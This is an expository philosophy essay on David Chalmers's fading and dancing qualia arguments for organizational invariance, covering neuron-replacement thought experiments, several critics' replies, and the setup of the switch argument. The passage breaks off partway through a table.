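# The dancing qualia argument for organizational invariance

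## Organizational invariance and the two ways it could be false

The dancing qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about which physical systems have conscious experiences and what those experiences are like. David Chalmers used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to defend the view that a system's experiences depend on how its parts affect one another and not on what the parts are made of. He gave a longer version in chapter 7 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In the thought experiment, a person looks at an apple while someone flips a switch in the person's head. The experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back, but the person, who is rational and fully attentive, notices nothing. Chalmers finds this so hard to believe that he concludes one of the assumptions leading to it is probably false.

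Philosophers use "qualia" (singular "quale") to mean what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the look of red or the feel of a headache. This meaning is enough for the dancing qualia argument, though some philosophers include more in the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* entry, Daniel Dennett takes qualia to be ineffable and private by definition, and Frank Jackson holds that no amount of physical information includes them.

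Chalmers assumes that experience depends lawfully on the physical world, and separates two further questions. The first, which physicalists and dualists dispute, is how strong the laws are. Consciousness may be nothing over and above the physical process, or the two may be connected by separate laws of nature that could have been different, as the law of gravity could. The second question is which physical properties the laws involve. These could be the brain's chemistry, its quantum-mechanical properties, or the pattern of causes and effects among its neurons. The dancing qualia argument is about the second question, and Chalmers's answer is the pattern of causes and effects.

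### Functional organization

Chalmers calls that pattern the system's functional organization. A description of it specifies a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and a set of rules. The rules determine each component's next state and the system's outputs from the inputs and the previous states of all the components. The description includes nothing else about the components.

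For example, suppose a device rings a bell at every fourth knock. It has two components, A and B, each of which can be in state 0 or 1. Every knock changes A's state, but it changes B's state only if A was in state 1 just before the knock. The bell rings if both components were in state 1 just before the knock. Nothing changes between knocks.

| Before the knock (A, B) | After the knock (A, B) | Output |
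|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | bell |

An engineer could build this from two small circuits, with low voltage for 0 and high voltage for 1. Two people could also do it, with a lowered hand for 0 and a raised hand for 1, as long as B watches A and one of them has the bell. Both systems *realize* the same functional organization because you can divide each into two parts whose causal relations match the rules. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block makes the same point with a Coke machine that takes nickels and dimes. The machine's table specifies how its two internal states connect to the coins, the Cokes and each other, but the states themselves can be almost anything.

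The rules must also be true of what the system would have done with a different input or from a different state, which is how Block states the requirement. Two strangers on a bench who happen to scratch their heads in the right order during four knocks do not realize the counter, because a knock at a different moment would not have moved their hands as the table requires. This matters for a worry that Chalmers takes up in *The Conscious Mind*, that the organization of a brain might turn up by accident in a pail of water or in the economy of Bolivia. The counter has four total states, so four conditionals cover everything a knock can do to it. A system with a billion parts and ten states for each part needs about $10^{10^9}$ conditionals, a one followed by a billion zeros, and they do not all hold reliably by accident.

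Two systems with the same functional organization are functional isomorphs, on two conditions.

The first is grain, or how finely one describes a system. Too coarse a description leaves out what drives behaviour. If you describe the bell device as a single box that either "has counted something" or "has counted nothing", you can no longer tell whether the next knock will ring the bell. Describing the brain as two interacting hemispheres is also too coarse. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, though a coarser level might do and a finer one might be necessary. Two systems can behave alike without sharing an organization. A wheel with four notches could also ring a bell at every fourth knock, but it has no A or B.

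The second condition is that the two systems be in corresponding states at the time in question. Chalmers notes that without this condition, a sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization, even though the twin certainly does not share his experiences.

According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, every functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences as that system. If a silicon system were a functional isomorph of someone tasting coffee, it would experience exactly the same taste. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is a conditional. It does not imply that anything other than neurons and their supporting cells could have the organization of a human brain. If nothing else could, the principle would still be true, but it would apply to far fewer systems.

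### Absent qualia and inverted qualia

One can deny the principle by holding that some isomorph of a conscious being has no experience at all (absent qualia), or that every isomorph has experiences but some have different ones, such as blue where the original has red (inverted qualia). Someone who holds the second view still accepts that organization determines whether a system is conscious, but thinks that something else, such as the physiology of the neurons, determines what its experiences are like.

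The best-known argument for absent qualia is Block's. He imagines that the government of China agrees to realize a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one very simple job, satellites display a letter that shows everyone the system's current state, and the population controls an artificial body by radio. By Block's description, this system has the organization of a human mind, yet one doubts that there is anything it is like to be the system. If that doubt is right, having the organization is not enough for having the experiences. Block's citizens carry out the lines of a machine table, a list of what to do in each state of the whole, so the system need not resemble a brain neuron by neuron. In Chalmers's retelling, each person stands in for one neuron, which he admits would take more people. His version is the more relevant one here because it is clearly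 an isomorph at the neural grain.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Chinese questions go in and Chinese answers come out. Searle concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff" for it. His argument concerns understanding, not experience, but Chalmers applies the example to consciousness, where it works in much the same way. Searle writes that a different chemistry might also produce a mind if it had the same causal powers as the brain, and that whether any does is an empirical matter.

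Inverted qualia have a longer history. In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", and nobody could ever find out. Locke's two men behave alike, but they need not be functional isomorphs. Philosophers including Sydney Shoemaker (1982) and Terence Horgan (1984), both cited by Chalmers, took up the case as an objection to functionalism, the family of views that define or explain mental states by their causal role.

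Shoemaker's argument starts with a single person. In the Stanford entry's version of this kind of argument, someone wakes up one morning, sees a red sky and blue tomatoes, and says so. Over time the person relearns the colour words and calls the sky "blue" again, while still remembering that it used to look different. Then the person forgets this. Their behaviour is now back to normal, apart from the amnesia, but the colours they see are presumably still swapped. If someone's colours can be swapped overnight, they could also have been swapped from birth.

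Chalmers accepts a good deal of this. He thinks it likely that a person with crossed wires from birth would see different colours while behaving like everyone else. But crossing the wires *changes* the functional organization. The sky used to send the person into one internal state and now sends them into another, and the crossed connection is still there after the relearning and the amnesia. The new state may come to play roughly the role that the old one played, but it would take a massive reorganization of the brain for it to play exactly that role, and in that case the old experience might well come back too. So the rewiring story tells against a coarse principle, on which any state that blue things cause and that leads to the word "blue" feels the same. It leaves the fine-grained principle alone. (There is also the complication that human colour space is lopsided. The most vivid yellows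 are much lighter than the most vivid blues, for example, so a swap might show in what people say. Chalmers waives this and grants his opponents a symmetrical space.)

He gives a similar reply to an argument for absent qualia based on blindsight, a condition in which patients can guess correctly about things they report not seeing. These patients have to be prompted, and they cannot use the information freely to guide their actions. Their functional organization therefore differs from that of people with normal sight, and this difference is how people noticed the condition.

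### Why intuition does not settle it

The remaining objection is the intuition that a nation with radios, or a set of pipes, is not the kind of thing that has experiences. The natural reply is that a brain does not look like that kind of thing either. Nobody seeing $10^{11}$ neurons for the first time would guess that they could produce the experience of smelling coffee, but they do. Chalmers adds that if you sped the Chinese population up by a factor of a million or so and shrank it to the size of a head, you would get something that looks a lot like a brain, with tiny people in place of neurons.

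Block anticipated this reply. He argued that we know brains have qualia, because we have both, and that this knowledge overrides any doubt about brains. We have no such knowledge about the nation with radios, and because its designers built it to mimic us, its screams and winces can be explained without pain. This seems right, and Chalmers concedes that the question stays open, but it only leaves the doubt about the nation unanswered and gives no reason to think the doubt correct. Shoemaker argued against Block that absent qualia are impossible, although he accepted that inverted qualia are possible. An experiment would not obviously help, because a functional isomorph gives the same answers as the original to every question, including questions about its experiences. Chalmers calls the result a stand-off and offers his thought experiments as a way to break it.

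### Which kind of possibility

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. It is nomologically possible (Chalmers also says "naturally" or "empirically" possible) if the actual laws of nature permit it, which is a stricter condition. It is logically possible for a plate released in a vacuum near a planet's surface to fly upward, but the laws of nature forbid it.

The distinction matters here because of zombies, imaginary creatures exactly like us in every physical respect but without conscious experience (*Zombies*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). Hardly anyone believes that they exist. Many philosophers hold that one can conceive of them without contradiction, though some, such as Kirk (2005), argue that the idea is incoherent. Chalmers is among the best-known defenders of their logical possibility, and uses it against physicalism earlier in the same book.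 Since two physical duplicates share their organization, a zombie twin would also be a functional isomorph without experience. Chalmers can therefore seem to contradict himself when he later defends organizational invariance.

Organizational invariance is compatible with the conceivability of zombies, because the principle is about what happens under the actual laws. In a world with zombies, the laws connecting organization to experience would be different or missing. The coherence of such a world is no evidence about the laws in ours, just as a coherent story about a universe without relativity is no evidence against Einstein's theory.

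For the same reason, part of Block's case stands even if Chalmers's argument succeeds. Block's target is the thesis that a mental state simply *is* a functional state, and an isomorph without experience refutes that thesis even if the laws of nature rule it out. He writes that his argument requires only metaphysical possibility, which covers whatever could really have been the case, under any laws. (Many philosophers count this as narrower than logical possibility, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Chalmers says explicitly that his counterarguments don't apply to people who argue only for possibility in this wide sense. He is arguing against those who think that a silicon isomorph built in the actual world might have no experiences or the wrong ones.

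### An argument from implausibility

Chalmers argues by *reductio ad absurdum*, assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove and deriving something unacceptable from it. In mathematics the unacceptable result is a contradiction, but Chalmers derives scenarios that he thinks are free of contradiction and very hard to believe. He starts from absent qualia to construct a series of partly replaced brains in which experience seems to fade unnoticed, and from inverted qualia to reach the switch between two circuits, where experience changes from red to blue unnoticed.

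This is a weaker kind of argument, but the logic is sound. If inverted qualia are possible only if dancing qualia are possible, then inverted qualia can be no more probable than dancing qualia. How much this achieves depends on how improbable dancing qualia are and on whether the possibility of inverted qualia does imply theirs. Chalmers acknowledges that an opponent can always hold that both are possible, but he claims that this means accepting something stranger than one would have expected. He does not think a better argument is available for consciousness, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He compares the scenarios to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to deal with, though it refutes none of them.

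If the arguments work, they support what Chalmers calls nonreductive functionalism, the view that functional organization suffices for experience as a matter of natural law. This view leaves open whether experience is anything more than organization. A property dualist, such as Chalmers, can read the principle as a law connecting two different things, while a physicalist can read it as a sign that they are one thing. The arguments cannot settle which reading is right, partly because they start from the observation that certain brains have experiences and do not show that those brains had to have any.

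The principle has opponents on both sides of that older dispute. A physicalist who identifies experience with some biochemical property has to reject it, and so does a dualist who thinks the laws linking experience to matter apply only to neurons, unless no other material could have the same organization.

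## Replacing a brain piece by piece: the fading qualia argument

If silicon cannot support experience, there could be a silicon system with exactly the functional organization of a conscious person but no experience. Chalmers calls this system Robot. In the fading qualia argument, he connects the person to Robot by a long series of hybrids, each almost identical to its neighbours, and asks what the hybrids in the middle experience. He thinks anyone who denies that Robot has experience must give an answer that is very hard to believe.

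The idea of swapping neurons for artificial parts is older than Chalmers's version. He credits Pylyshyn (1980), Savitt (1982) and Cuda (1985), among others. Pylyshyn and Savitt were both replying to Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in the journal that had published it.

### The series

In the first hybrid, a chip replaces one neuron. Converters turn the incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn that response into the electrical and chemical output the neuron would have produced. The neighbouring neurons receive what they would have received anyway, so the functional organization stays the same.

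In the second hybrid, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. The two chips need no converters between them, because they can exchange signals over an ordinary digital connection instead of releasing and detecting chemicals. Later hybrids contain larger and larger groups of chips, with no biochemistry inside a group and converters only around its edge. At the end of the series no neuron is left, and converters link the chips to the sense organs and muscles. Chalmers ignores the glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, but adds that if they contribute to the processing, they belong to the functional organization and chips replace them too.

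Every hybrid is a functional isomorph of the original person, so they would all say the same things in the same situations.

### Vanishing or fading

The original person is at a basketball game, hearing fans shout, smelling junk food, feeling a throbbing headache and seeing the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot is at the same game and makes the same remarks, but by assumption experiences nothing. So experience must disappear somewhere along the series, either at a single replacement or gradually over many.

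If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a full field of experience and none. A threshold at 50 percent of the brain seems as arbitrary as one at 25 percent, and one could run the series again inside the critical neuron until exchanging a few molecules ended the whole experience of the basketball game. Chalmers also argues that a law with this consequence would be unlike any other. In every fundamental law known so far, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and combining continuous dependences never produces a jump. Small causes can have large effects in complicated systems, but he points out that the affected magnitude still passes through the values in between, which would be a case of fading.

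In the 1995 paper, Chalmers adds that one could swap the critical neuron and its chip back and forth, switching experience on and off on demand. Mogensen finds this part less persuasive. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, nobody notices the gaps, because nobody is conscious during their own gaps.

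The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers calls a system about halfway along the series Joe. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe sees a faded pink, and several shades that the original can tell apart look the same to him. The roar of the crowd is a distant rumble to him, and the headache is a mild twinge. The details could differ, and experience could probably fade in ways no one can imagine. But if the loss isn't sudden, experience must become less bright before it disappears, and some of its distinctions must disappear before others.

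Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is wrong on both counts. On a functional account of judgment, according to which a subject's functional organization determines what the subject believes, he also *believes* that he is having all these rich experiences. Yet he isn't distracted, confused or ill, and his reasoning works as well as the original person's. Chalmers's objection to fading is that in every case we know, a rational conscious being in this condition is capable of judging its own experience more or less correctly. (Searle suggests that the subject would notice and be unable to say so, but Chalmers replies that an unchanged organization has no room for the new belief.)

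Experience fades in ordinary life, such as when someone falls asleep, and it presumably also declines gradually as one goes back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites. In these cases, function declines too. A drowsy person doesn't believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog, whose colour experience is poorer than ours, is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, by contrast, can still distinguish every wavelength that the original person can.

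Chalmers concludes that experience probably does not fade along the series. Since it doesn't vanish at a single step either, Robot has experiences too. He allows that an opponent can accept that Joe is badly mistaken about his own experience. Whether a rational subject could be so mistaken becomes a sharper question when the subject is switched between two circuits.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) sets out three possibilities for a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced. His consciousness could vanish at a threshold, fade, or persist, and functionalism requires that it persist. According to the paper, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch's argument commits them to fading. They advocate integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure and denies it to conventional digital computers. The paper then supposes that the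 patient also advocates the theory. He will still insist that he is conscious as his neurons are replaced.

The argument doesn't depend on chips. Chalmers also runs it with tiny people in place of neurons. The people can instead be of normal size and sit outside the head, connected by radio, which makes the system something like Block's nation. He then has fewer and fewer people share the work, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does it all with marks on paper. This is close to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating symbols he doesn't understand. If the causal organization survives all these changes, the same argument applies, and the system has experiences. These experiences belong to the system, not to the person doing the paperwork, who only keeps the causal process going.

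### Why it is not a sorites argument

Some people read the replacement argument as a sorites argument, like the one that starts with a heap of sand, adds that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and concludes that a single grain is a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, presents it as an induction in which replacing one neuron is a negligible change, so the person's consciousness stays the same. Repeating this until no neurons are left leads to the conclusion that the final silicon brain must be conscious.

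Chalmers objects to one system in the series, Joe, and his objection would be the same if Joe were described without the rest of the series. He doesn't assume that a single replacement never makes a difference. An argument built on that premise would be a bad one, because many negligible changes can add up to a large one. He grants that experience might decline by tiny steps and eventually run out, just as a heap does. To answer him, one has to argue that Joe is plausible or describe the series in a way that doesn't include Joe.

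### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Chalmers doesn't think practical obstacles matter much. We have artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle, even if, say, the skull didn't have enough space for the chips. Gradual replacement will be possible between some pairs of systems, and it would be odd if organizational invariance held for those pairs and failed for the others.

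A more serious worry is that nothing made of silicon could do what a neuron does. In 1967 Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures with very different bodies share some psychological properties. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, considers this much less likely than it once seemed. Cao's reasons are that what a thing does limits what it can be made of, and that neuroscience has found that much of what matters in the brain goes beyond all-or-nothing electrical signals. In an exchange with Michael Tye, Block gives the examples of neurotransmitters that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and of gap junctions, which are direct connections between some neurons through which many kinds of molecules can flow. It may be difficult or impossible to simulate all this in real time in a small space, though Block assumes for the sake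 of argument that the replacement works.

Chalmers replies that even if neurons did something uncomputable that no chip could match, the principle would be untouched, since it is conditional. This is correct, but without silicon isomorphs there is no series from neurons to silicon, and no Joe in the middle of it, so the thought experiment gives no support to the principle. It would have to use other materials that can take over a neuron's job, if there are any.

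Godfrey-Smith denies that the notion of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), a talk that credits Cao throughout, he argues that functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the chip than in the neuron, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronized, then what the system does has changed, even if only a tiny bit. He expects such differences to accumulate in the brain and in behaviour as replacements go on, so he sees no reason to think that experience stays the same.

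This poses some difficulty for the definition of an isomorph. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine behaviour, but behaviour can also be described at different grains. For example, an arm may rise a millimetre higher than it did last time. If such details count, perhaps only a near-perfect physical copy of a brain is an isomorph. Otherwise, isomorphs can differ functionally in small ways.

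Chalmers has an answer in *The Conscious Mind*, which he brought up at Godfrey-Smith's talk. Brains are noisy, so the same operation gives slightly different results each time. A replacement only has to give a result within the range the brain might have produced. Godfrey-Smith responds that neurons also change through their own activity and don't respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. Because the rules they follow keep changing, small differences compound over time, and comparing single operations doesn't reveal this.

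If Joe's reactions are a few milliseconds late but he still believes that the uniforms look bright to him, he is as badly wrong about his experience as before, and Chalmers can repeat his complaint. If the differences grow until Joe thinks and talks differently, faded experience is no longer so strange, but Joe isn't even approximately an isomorph. Godfrey-Smith seems to need the differences to become large. Whether they would with good enough chips is an empirical question. He doesn't claim to have shown that biology matters to experience, only that the replacement argument doesn't force anyone to deny it.

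Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, distinguishes between simulating causes and having them. A computer can model every cause and effect in a furnace, but the model won't heat a house. A simulated heart pumps no blood, although a synthetic one does, and nothing moves in a simulation of the planets. Harnad argues that feeling, like heat or motion, might depend on physical dynamics that a computer only represents. He doesn't insist that these dynamics be neural.

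Unlike the simulated furnace, the chips in Chalmers's series act on real neurons and eventually on real muscles. But a system could share the brain's whole pattern of causes and still lack whatever physical process feeling requires. Chalmers agrees that this happens with other properties. If you gradually replaced the parts involved in digestion with pieces of metal, preserving the causal pattern, digestion would eventually stop. The conditional reply doesn't help here, because Harnad is willing to grant that a system could behave exactly like us and still doubts that it would feel anything. Chalmers needs a relevant difference between digestion and experience, and Joe's case provides one. Unlike a metal stomach, which isn't mistaken about whether it is digesting, Joe is mistaken about nearly everything he feels, because his experience has faded and his beliefs about it have not.

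### Neither vivid nor faded

Mogensen tries to describe the series so that it never includes Joe as Chalmers imagines him. Chalmers assumes that a system partway along must have the original person's vivid experience of the game (E), some weaker experience or none. On Mogensen's description, it becomes *indeterminate* whether the system has E, but the system still determinately has no other experience.

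| Part of the series | Does it have E? | Does it have any other experience? | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes | No | Yes |
| Middle | Indeterminate | No | Indeterminate |
| Late | No | No | No |

The case for this view starts by supposing that experiences are patterns of brain activity, in the way that water is H2O. Some evidence suggests that a conscious experience involves synchronized activity across large parts of the brain. As chips replace neurons, such a large-scale pattern doesn't turn into a different pattern, because the organization stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

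Supervaluationism, one of the theories of vagueness that treat borderline statements as neither true nor false, makes the proposal more exact. On this theory, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise. Suppose "brain activity" could reasonably require anything from 30 to 70 percent of a system's active parts to be neurons. The statement that a system has brain activity is then true if 80 percent of those parts are neurons. If 50 percent are, the statement holds on about half of the precise versions, so it is neither true nor false, but it can be called true to degree one half. This degree declines gradually as the share of neurons falls. Nothing disappears suddenly, in the sense that it is never true of two neighbouring systems in the series that the first has brain activity and the second lacks it, since at most a few of the precise versions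 put the boundary exactly between them.

No one is badly wrong about their experience either. If it is true that a system is conscious, it has experience E and describes it correctly. Joe may say that he is definitely conscious when this is indeterminate, but anyone who denies that Robot has experience already accepts that Robot makes the same claim falsely. Chalmers's principle about self-knowledge generalizes from familiar conscious beings, none of whom is an uncontroversial borderline case.

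This answer needs two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have vague boundaries. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that it can't, and that there is always a fact about whether a system has any experience at all. Mogensen replies that evolution from single cells to people was gradual, which makes a sharp line between unconscious and conscious life hard to believe. He also thinks that assuming a sharp line here comes close to begging the question, because if consciousness is a form of brain activity and "brain activity" is vague, we should expect borderline cases of consciousness. This seems a fair defence of physicalists who identify experience with brain activity. It is less clear that a dualist who thinks only neurons produce experience can use it, because on that view experience is something beyond brain activity, and the vagueness of the word "brain"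 doesn't make experience vague.

The second assumption is about wholes and parts, and it matters because Chalmers never specifies the order in which the neurons are replaced. Suppose surgeons replace all the neurons that encode visual information and leave the others alone. One might expect Joe to keep his hearing, his headache and the smell of junk food but have no visual experience. He would still claim to see the uniforms, so Chalmers would again have his absurd case.

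To block this, Mogensen assumes that the remaining activity can't produce experiences by itself. On this view, which he calls neural holism, the sound and the smell are conscious only as parts of one overall pattern. If that pattern still counts as brain activity, all of E is present, including the visual part. If it doesn't, none of E is present, and if it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether each part of E is present. Neural holism still allows people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex to have experiences, since the rest of their brain forms an overall pattern of brain activity that lacks visual information. In Joe's case, the visual information is present and contributes to the pattern, but the chips make it doubtful whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity.

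Neural holism follows from phenomenal holism if experiences are patterns of brain activity. Phenomenal holism is the more general view that any part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. The view is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats, so he isn't well placed to object. Others can reject it, perhaps because they agree with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for introspective report, so a healthy subject's experience could differ from what they can say about it. Chalmers's argument assumes that this doesn't happen. Mogensen admits that there may be a way to reject holism without this problem.

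### Sudden loss reconsidered

The answer so far relies on truth-value gaps, and even with them it doesn't fully avoid sharp boundaries. Under supervaluationism, it is true that *some* system is the last one with E, because there is a last one on each precise version of "brain activity", but this isn't true of any particular system. On a rival theory, epistemicism, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. One particular replacement then ends the experience, which is still vivid at that moment.

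Mogensen argues that this isn't as bad as it sounds. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence, it describes the socks as bright yellow. The content stays the same while the writing fades, and it is lost all at once when there is no longer a sentence.

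Experiences also have content, since they present the world as being a certain way. In Joe's case, the chips may be gradually removing what carries that content while the game looks as bright to him as ever. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they generally end up attending to the blue of the sky. If it is at least rare or difficult to become aware of anything else about an experience, it isn't surprising that Joe notices nothing wrong, since the content of his experience hasn't changed.

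This also weakens the complaint about strange laws of nature. If an experience is a pattern of brain activity, the cut-off falls wherever brain activity ends, and no extra law is needed to make experience jump. But this requires brain activity to end at a particular neuron. Epistemicists already accept sharp cut-offs of this kind for heaps. Most other people will find such a cut-off hard to accept, but it is no harder to accept for experience than for brain activity.

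Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss with mathematics. They accept that continuous equations don't produce instantaneous jumps, but argue that the important thing about a system is often where it settles, and that this can change abruptly. In their example, the vividness of experience $H$ changes over time according to

$$\dot H = LH + H^3 - H^5,$$

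where $\dot H$ is the rate of change and $L$ tracks the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. The system can rest where $\dot H = 0$. One such value is $H = 0$, or no experience. The stable vivid value is given by

$$H^2 = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4L}}{2}.$$

At $L = 0$ this gives $H = 1$. As $L$ falls to $-1/4$, the vivid value declines smoothly to about 0.71. Below $-1/4$ the square root has no real value and the vivid resting point no longer exists, so a tiny further decrease in $L$ ends a fairly vivid experience, with $H$ falling to 0.

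Mogensen has two main replies. The first is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. The second is that $H$ still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls. The equation doesn't determine whether this takes a second or an hour until someone specifies the units of time. Just below the threshold, the fall begins very slowly because $\dot H$ is close to zero there, so a patient who crossed the threshold would be Joe for a while. The second reply seems weaker if the hybrids are separate systems that have all had time to settle, since two neighbours could then differ in the way Sebastián and Martínez describe.

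The first reply is harder to overcome. Neuroscience does use similar mathematics, for instance in Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues' *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025). But conscious access, in which information becomes available for report and reasoning, is part of functional organization, so it stays the same throughout Chalmers's series. Sebastián and Martínez need an abrupt change in experience that comes from the material alone.

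### Less experience of the same kind

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) suggests that Joe's experience could fade without changing in quality. He begins with two brains in exactly the same state and argues that there are two experiences. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering, and there would be no moral objection to it. The amount of an experience can therefore vary while its character stays the same.

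Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience need not be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program has experiences, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, but each of these gates gives the correct output with a probability of only 99 percent. Occasionally, by luck, every part works correctly for a whole run. Bostrom considers a range of computers on such lucky runs, with less and less reliable parts, until the outputs of the parts are completely random. The first computer certainly runs the program, but the last only produces the right sequence by accident. The experience must disappear somewhere in between, but a sharp cut-off is implausible, and there is no reason for sounds to disappear before colours, because every part of the experience depends on equally unreliable components.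 Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience decreases as the parts become less reliable. A system might have 0.85 of a stream of experience, and if the experience is pain, there is less pain in the same sense that one person in pain involves less pain than two.

If this happened to Joe, the uniforms would look as bright as ever. The quality of his experience would not change, so there would be no change for him to miss.

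Mogensen objects that Bostrom doesn't say what happens at the end of the series. If the quality of experience never changes, Robot is conscious too, and if it stays the same until the last step and then disappears, the loss is sudden. Bostrom could perhaps answer that the quantity of experience had shrunk to almost nothing by then, so the last step removes very little. But it's not clear why the quantity should shrink. In his example it shrinks because the parts become unreliable, whereas Chalmers's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace. Bostrom shows at most that a third kind of fading is possible, and he says that organizational invariance may be plausible on other grounds.

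### Why inverted qualia survive

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has experiences of some kind, not that they are the same as the original person's.

Suppose that Robot sees blue where the original person sees red. A system halfway between them might see purple. It calls the uniforms "red", but so does Robot, and anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts this. The halfway system is otherwise right about its experience. Its colours are as vivid as it says, and it sees two different shades where it claims to. Joe was absurd because he kept reporting an intensity and many distinctions that his experience had lost. Here, as Chalmers points out, the structure of experience stays the same throughout the series. The colours can therefore shift gradually from red to blue without any system being as wrong about itself as Joe.

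## From a series of brains to a switch in one brain

The gradual shift from red to blue poses no problem because each system in the series has only one of the colour experiences, so none overlooks a difference between two of them. In the dancing qualia argument, Chalmers therefore imagines two systems from such a series in one head, with a switch between them.

Others had come close to this before. In Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), a switch passes control of a man's body back and forth between his brain and a computer copy of it, and he can't tell which one is controlling it. Chalmers names the story as a distant inspiration and mentions related cases in Shoemaker (1982) and Seager (1991). As *The Conscious Mind* was going to press, he discovered that Arnold Zuboff had published essentially the same argument in 1994. Zuboff drew a stronger conclusion from it. He argued that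 dancing qualia are impossible a priori, meaning that reasoning alone can rule them out, and took this to support a reductive kind of functionalism.

Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. Two functional isomorphs have different experiences. A person looking at an apple sees red, and a silicon isomorph of that person sees blue. (This is the assumption that Chalmers wants to refute.)
2. A series of partly replaced brains joins the two, and every system in it is a functional isomorph of the others.
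3. Somewhere in the series there are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but differ noticeably in experience.
4. A backup circuit and a switch can turn one of these two systems into the other inside a single head.
5. Flipping the switch changes the subject's experience and leaves the subject's functional organization as it would have been without the flip.
6. A subject whose organization is as it would have been notices nothing, even when rational and fully attentive.
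7. It is extremely implausible that such a subject could fail to notice a significant change in their own experience.

So the assumption that the two isomorphs have different experiences is probably false.

"Red" and "blue" here mean the kinds of experience the original person has when looking at apples and at the sky. "Noticeably" in the third premise means that someone who had both experiences could tell them apart.

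Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces the fading argument to two premises. One could shorten the dancing argument in the same way, but this would hide the construction that leads from inverted qualia to dancing qualia, which is less straightforward than it looks.

### Red to blue in ten stretches

Taking the systems in the series whose brains are 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100 percent chips gives eleven systems with ten stretches between them. Chalmers claims that at least one stretch must contain a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between experiencing red and experiencing blue.

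To put numbers on this, suppose that red and blue lie 30 just-noticeable steps apart, where one step is the smallest difference in colour experience that a person can notice. If every stretch covered less than 3 steps, all ten together would cover less than 30, and the series would never arrive at blue. So at least one stretch covers 3 steps or more. In general, if the two ends are $D$ steps apart and there are $n$ stretches, the longest stretch $d_{\max}$ satisfies

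$$d_{\max} \ge \frac{D}{n}.$$

How the colours change along the way doesn't matter. They can shift evenly, jump about, or pass through colours that nobody with an ordinary brain can experience, since a detour only makes the total change larger.

This calculation assumes that differences in experience can be too small to notice and still add up. Chalmers defends this with an example. Suppose that two shades of paint always produce the same experience when someone can't tell them apart. One could then change the paint from red to blue in a thousand unnoticeable steps, and the experience would never change. Since red and blue paint clearly produce different experiences, some of the unnoticeable steps must change the experience.

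Smaller inversions can slip through. If the two isomorphs' experiences are only 9 steps apart, each of the ten stretches may cover 0.9 of a step, and nobody would notice any of them. Nothing is special about a tenth, though, and a larger circuit catches smaller inversions:

| Share of the brain behind the switch | Number of stretches | Inversion large enough to guarantee a noticeable stretch |
|---|---|---|
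| 10 percent | 10 | 10 steps |
| 20 percent | 5 | 5 steps |
| 25 percent | 4 | 4 steps |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2 steps |

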